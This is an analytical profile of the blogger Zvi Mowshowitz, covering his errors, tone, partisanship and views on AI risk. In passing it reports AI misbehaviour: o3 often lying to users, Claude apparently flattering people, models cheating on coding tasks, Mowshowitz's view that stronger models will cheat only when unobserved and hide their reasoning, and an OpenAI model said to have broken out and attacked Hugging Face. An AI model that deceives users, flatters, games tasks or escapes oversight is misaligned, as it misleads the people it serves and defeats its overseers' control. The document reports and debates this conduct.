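LessWrong commenters pointed out two weaker passages in the follow-up. In one, Mowshowitz responded to Achiam's claim that almost all of Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been wrong. Instead of arguing the details, he asked two AI models to assess the predictions, and both leaned towards "mostly true". A commenter asked one of the models, Claude, the same question about Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry's claims, and it rated his predictions "Mostly True" as well. This made the test poor evidence for Yudkowsky, and the commenter suspected that Claude tends to describe people favourably.

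In the second passage, Mowshowitz defended Yudkowsky's proposal for an international agreement against building AGI, with physical force as the last resort. He wrote that every law and treaty works this way and can work no other way. A commenter correctly replied that states usually settle treaty violations without threatening war. Mowshowitz's claim was much broader than his defence of Yudkowsky required.

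Smaller slips are common. On the day it came out, *AI #197* mistakenly linked the title of an essay by Amodei to Mowshowitz's post about OpenAI's measurements of its models. *AI #196* spells the researcher Paul Christiano's surname correctly once and wrongly a few words later. The follow-up, written to represent Achiam accurately, includes one passage twice in a long quotation from him. None of these errors changes the meaning, but they are to be expected from a writer who publishes this much with so little time to reread.

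These examples are not enough to estimate the blog's error rate. Achiam's case is well documented because Mowshowitz documented it himself, and because it concerned a named person at a prominent company who could answer. Nobody has checked a random sample of the blog's claims against the original sources, so it is unknown whether the blog is more accurate or less accurate than most technology journalism.

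Mowshowitz's description page asks readers to report errors in the comments and promises a quick fix. But in a 2025 exchange on LessWrong with John David Pressman, a writer on AI, he warned that his reading of comments there, even on his own posts, was "highly unreliable", and said a private message or email would reach him fairly dependably. Many of his best-informed critics write on LessWrong, so he may never see a sound correction posted there. A person he has misquoted has good reason to email him, but a reader who notices a mistake about treaties will probably just leave a comment.

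## Complaints of partisanship on AI risk and of a harsh tone

Mowshowitz's mistake about Joshua Achiam made Achiam, who worried less about AI than Mowshowitz did, look more dismissive than he was. Haste is enough to explain the mistake, but a critic could fairly ask whether Mowshowitz would have checked the quotation more carefully if it had embarrassed an ally. People who call him partisan may mean that he has a side, that he weighs evidence to suit it, or that he is unfair to those who disagree. Having a side is not a fault, since he is open about it. The other two would be faults, and a writer can easily commit one without the other.

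### What he believes and what he wants

Mowshowitz puts his p(doom), his probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at about 70%, and the figure has barely moved. In September 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he was staying at 0.7 and leaning upwards, and that nobody could reasonably give such a number to two digits. The description of the show's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show* episode, from December 2025, gives his estimate as 60–70%. He was still using 70% when he returned to the show in August 2026.

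The day before that August recording, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, tweeted that "with even moderate prudence" things would probably go extraordinarily well. Mowshowitz thought good odds would take much more than that, and that even if people did everything basically right, the danger would remain large unless countries cooperated in a way that has little precedent. He also didn't expect moderate prudence. OpenAI had just tested a new model's hacking skills with its safeguards lowered and, by his account, nobody checked for a week while the model broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

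Labenz put a more hopeful case to Mowshowitz, from the safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), who had cut his p(doom) from around 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple reasoned that training models on written principles makes them behave well, that heavy training on tasks with checkable answers makes them behave badly, and that customers will push companies towards the first method. Mowshowitz also places much of his hope in written principles, but he pointed out that Anthropic's Claude, which is trained that way, had misbehaved too. He doubted that every company would adopt the better method. He also doubted that customers would push for it, since they had kept using OpenAI's o3, which often lied to them, because it was the smartest model available.

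His other objection concerns what p(doom) includes. He argued that if alignment has a 95% chance of success, p(doom) is at least 5% and could be far higher. People might tell perfectly obedient AIs to compete for money and resources. Those who handed over the most decisions would win, and humans could end up with no control over events.

Mowshowitz is just as doubtful about relying on many imperfect safeguards at once. Today's models sometimes cheat on programming tasks so clumsily that their developers notice. He expects a more capable model to cheat only when it predicts that nobody will catch it, and to become able to hide its reasoning and plans at about the same stage, so the safeguards would fail more or less together. At best, he thinks, they allow a short time to find something better. When he suggested what might work instead, he reminded listeners that he is not a machine learning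 expert and told them to take his specific ideas with "copious amounts of salt".

The policies he wants are milder than his 70% figure might suggest. According to the August show notes, he opposes laws that dictate how companies train their models, because governments are too slow to undo a bad requirement. He prefers strict liability, which would hold developers responsible for serious harm by their AI however careful they were. As an easy first step, he would exempt the laboratories from antitrust law so they could test each other's models and make safety agreements. He would then open similar channels to China.

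He would slow AI down by limiting training runs and the computing power that companies can spend on unreleased models. He thinks delaying public releases could leave companies using far stronger models internally than anyone outside can see. He would start campaigning for a global pause if AI took over AI research on a large scale and began improving itself, or if a biological or computer threat arose that nobody could counter by releasing a better model first. Labenz said in introducing the episode that self-improvement seemed to be starting already, so the first condition may be met soon.

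Mowshowitz promises on Don't Worry About the Vase to avoid heavily political topics as far as he can and to look for useful changes that cut across party lines. AI policy makes this difficult. In the September 2025 interview he said that Nvidia had effectively captured the US government on chip exports, and complained that the Department of Energy was at war with windmills. His reasons concerned AI, since he wanted to keep advanced chips from China and thought America would need the power, but a supporter of the administration could understandably take the remarks as ordinary partisanship.

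### Does he weigh evidence evenly?

A dispute in June 2025 is a good test of the partisanship complaint. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published AI 2027, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive by 2027, along with a forecast of when AI would do an AI researcher's coding 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper. A physicist who blogs as Titotal published a long attack on the forecast. Mowshowitz broadly agreed with AI 2027, so he had a motive to dismiss the attack.

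In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the critique and conceded several points. He agreed that the forecasters had allowed for too little uncertainty, and that one of their arguments for accelerating progress pointed to slower growth. He also accepted that the model broke when titotal changed its starting point, writing that nobody would give a 5.8% chance of superhuman coders in 2025 if AI could so far manage only tasks lasting fifteen nanoseconds. But he thought titotal was judging a forecast by the standards of a physics model, when people have to make decisions with whatever estimates they have. His treatment of the mathematics is fair, and a reader could learn from it what was wrong with the forecast.

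Mowshowitz was less even-handed about tone. He objected to titotal's title calling the timeline model "bad", saying readers would have understood the disagreement without that word. He quoted Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who thought the title perfectly reasonable, and replied that the title made sense if titotal's goal was to lower the forecast's prestige. He then listed the latest headlines on titotal's blog, most of them sceptical of AI or of the people who write about it, and added that he was not saying titotal had an axe to grind, "but it is what it is".

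The list shows that titotal often argues against that circle, and one tagline describes the blog as usually about "debunking singularity nerds". But the list has no bearing on whether titotal's criticisms are correct, and Mowshowitz had just accepted many of them. Anyone could draw up a similar list for Kokotajlo or Mowshowitz.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post accused him of an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a strict standard applied only to the other side. The commenter argued that AI 2027 was also meant to raise the prestige of a view, through storytelling and a large publicity campaign. The commenter was about 95% sure that Mowshowitz had never seriously criticised it for that. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had worked on AI 2027, disagreed, saying that it contained nothing as crude as putting "bad" in a title and that dozens of people or more had commented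 on its drafts.

The review of the drafts is a weaker defence than it sounds, because almost none of the story's reviewers had looked at the timeline model, according to a member of the AI 2027 team in the same thread. The team member added that the model had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the story, and that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms beforehand. The commenter has the stronger argument about double standards, but the charge comes mainly from one person in one thread and concerns a few paragraphs that Mowshowitz told readers they could skip.

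His reading habits may slant the blog more than any single post. On the August podcast he said that he follows roughly 500 Twitter accounts, including some people who disagree with him. He finds David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, obnoxious and disingenuous, and never wants to read him. He lets himself ignore a post by Sacks unless someone he follows shares it or it goes viral, in which case he has to consider whether it matters. That way he does not miss important news just because he dislikes its author, but he mostly sees such opponents when they have said something striking enough to spread, which is probably when they are least measured.

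### The exchange with John David Pressman

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Mowshowitz collected reactions to it in a long roundup. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident, and he did not endorse their demand for a halt to AI development. But he called their overconfidence a reasonable mistake in context and said that they held themselves to much higher standards than most of their critics did, though he offered no comparison to support this. He also suggested that many of the attacks were motivated by worries about looking respectable.

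Pressman had reviewed the book and judged it "okay". Mowshowitz reported that Pressman agreed with most of its individual statements but disliked its parables and thought AI much easier to align than the book claims. Pressman believed, for instance, that researchers had solved the problem of getting human values into a machine, though he still expected things to go badly on the present course. Mowshowitz wrote that there was "a lot of personal animus going on here", and that Pressman greatly overstated his case and "deliberately presents the case in a hostile and esoteric manner". But he also saw something real and important in Pressman's arguments, and himself thought alignment less difficult than the book claims, largely for related reasons.

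Pressman replied in the LessWrong comments that he found the section angrier than the rest of the roundup. He asked what he had done to deserve this, since Mowshowitz seemed less frustrated by people who made much worse arguments in bad faith. He thought his review was a lot nicer than most people had expected. He denied being hostile and esoteric, and said that if anything he had done worse by mostly not writing his case down, because he disliked stating an intuition before he could state it rigorously. He linked to several pieces that explained parts of his case and invited Mowshowitz to ask him questions.

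Mowshowitz conceded that if Pressman had taken it that way, the passage was "a miss in at least some ways, which is on me". He said he had written it in frustration, not anger. He had read Pressman's review as hostile and seen Pressman's remarks about Yudkowsky over the years as part of a consistent campaign. He had once worked hard to understand Pressman's statements but had mostly given up. Weaker critics didn't bother him because he expected nothing better from them, so his irritation with Pressman was partly a sign of respect.

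He also said he had not simply asked because he expected the conversation to be painful and slow. He grouped Pressman with the circle around Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies how language models behave, and expected that if he spoke up there, people would lecture him, shout at him and treat him as an idiot. This made him sad, because he was curious about their ideas, and he acknowledged that both sides might gain a lot by putting up with some awkwardness. He could not remember the incidents that had given him this impression.

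Pressman answered that he and Janus differ a good deal, and that anyone who treats them as one viewpoint will get very confused. He also admitted to feeling contempt when people challenge statements he considers obvious. His example was that humans "don't natively generalize their values out of distribution", meaning that people's values don't automatically tell them how to judge something truly new. Another commenter thought this was about half right and said Pressman's conclusion didn't follow from it. The complaint that Pressman is hard to follow has some basis, since a different reader in the thread had to reread part of his review to understand it.

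The roundup supports Pressman's complaint about tone. Mowshowitz was much warmer toward Gary Marcus, the critic of AI industry claims, although he thought Marcus's review repeated several common misunderstandings. He quoted Marcus's list of eight points of agreement with the authors, patiently explained where he thought Marcus had misread them, and ended with "More like this, please". He was hard on another reviewer, Clara Collier, calling her response very disappointing because he expected better from her publication. This fits his explanation that he is harshest when he expects more. A newcomer who judges arguments by his tone will therefore often mistake the better argument for the worse one.

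Mowshowitz's lack of evidence is a bigger problem than his harshness. He told readers that Pressman was being obscure deliberately and out of personal animus, but quoted nothing that would let them judge either claim. When challenged, he couldn't recall examples. It would have been fair to write that he found the argument hard to follow and thought it overstated. He deserves credit for answering at length and in public, and for admitting his part in the misunderstanding.

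### Named documents and unnamed opponents

Mowshowitz is usually fairer when he responds to a specific text. In March 2025, OpenAI published an account of how it thinks about safety. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called the document mostly very good, thanked the company for its openness, and urged other labs to write something similar. He then rejected three of its underlying assumptions.

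One assumption is that AI can remain a "mere tool". Mowshowitz accepted that this was possible in theory, but expected competition to prevent it, because people would give AI goals, let it act alone, and remove human supervisors once they slowed things down. Another is that the economy will stay normal in the basic sense that people keep their property, their savings and access to necessities like water. He did not think this was at all safe to assume.

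OpenAI also assumed that AI would progress without sudden jumps, so releasing each model would teach people how to make the next one safe. Mowshowitz supported this approach for the models of the time, with proper precautions, but thought a safety method could work for several models and then stop working. He defended OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, which the company now considered too cautious. GPT-2 had turned out not to be dangerous, he wrote, but a gradual release let OpenAI find that out while it could still withdraw the model. He quoted long passages of OpenAI's text beside his objections, so readers who side with the company can see where he disagrees.

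In the same post he treated other opponents very differently. He wrote of an "Anarchist Caucus" that regards any human ability to coordinate as tyranny, and a "Suicide Caucus" that wants everyone to race ahead because cooperation with enemies is hard. He called the first group's position extreme and insane. He named no members in that passage and quoted nobody, so readers can't tell whether anyone holds these views as he described them. Many people who want open models, which anyone can download and run, have the more ordinary worry that a few companies or governments will control the world's most powerful technology. They could reasonably object to being grouped with anarchists.

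He put their worry much better in the August 2026 interview. If a single group controls the strongest AI, he said, it has room to be careful, but it also holds frightening power over everyone else. If nobody is in control, competition determines what happens and humans gradually lose out. He found both prospects terrifying. He still believes that the people most worried about concentrated power reject it without noticing that they have ruled out every solution to the second problem, but in the interview he admitted that those solutions have a serious downside.

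### Is he too friendly to Anthropic?

Campaigners who want the laboratories stopped could accuse Mowshowitz of the opposite bias. A detailed case is hard to find, but there is some evidence for one. According to notes produced with an AI tool, he called work at Anthropic a "net good idea" on the September 2025 podcast, though he said other employers might offer more influence. By August 2026 he was having Claude check his finished posts for errors, weak spots and points of disagreement. He had tried an OpenAI model but dropped it because he found it obnoxious, and wrong at least half the time when its stated confidence was 99%. Anthropic's product therefore comments on posts about Anthropic and its rivals before they are published, although Mowshowitz writes them and decides which suggestions to accept.

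There is also considerable evidence of his independence. In that August episode, which Anthropic sponsored, he said that Claude "did not cover itself in glory". He has also argued that the company has no real plan for handling superhuman AI. His 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours is stronger evidence, because he used it to attack his hosts' advice on taking jobs at frontier laboratories. He objected especially to building career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation to use for good later. Many of his readers come from the community that 80,000 Hours advises, so he was criticising friends on a question that affects their careers. His later approval of work at Anthropic is compatible with this if he thinks the company is better than its rivals, but it makes his position much more moderate than the campaigners'.

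### Asking to be left out

People who are tired of appearing in Mowshowitz's posts can accept his offer, made on Don't Worry About the Vase, to keep their name "out of my mouth". He makes an exception for those closely involved in events, which presumably covers laboratory heads and senior officials. The offer is generous to minor figures, and few journalists would make it.

The offer does little for a critic who wants a fair hearing. A critic who accepts it avoids further harsh words but loses the chance to have their arguments discussed, and readers hear from one fewer opponent. Pressman wanted more attention to his ideas, and told Mowshowitz that people should ask him about alignment ten to a hundred times more often than they do.
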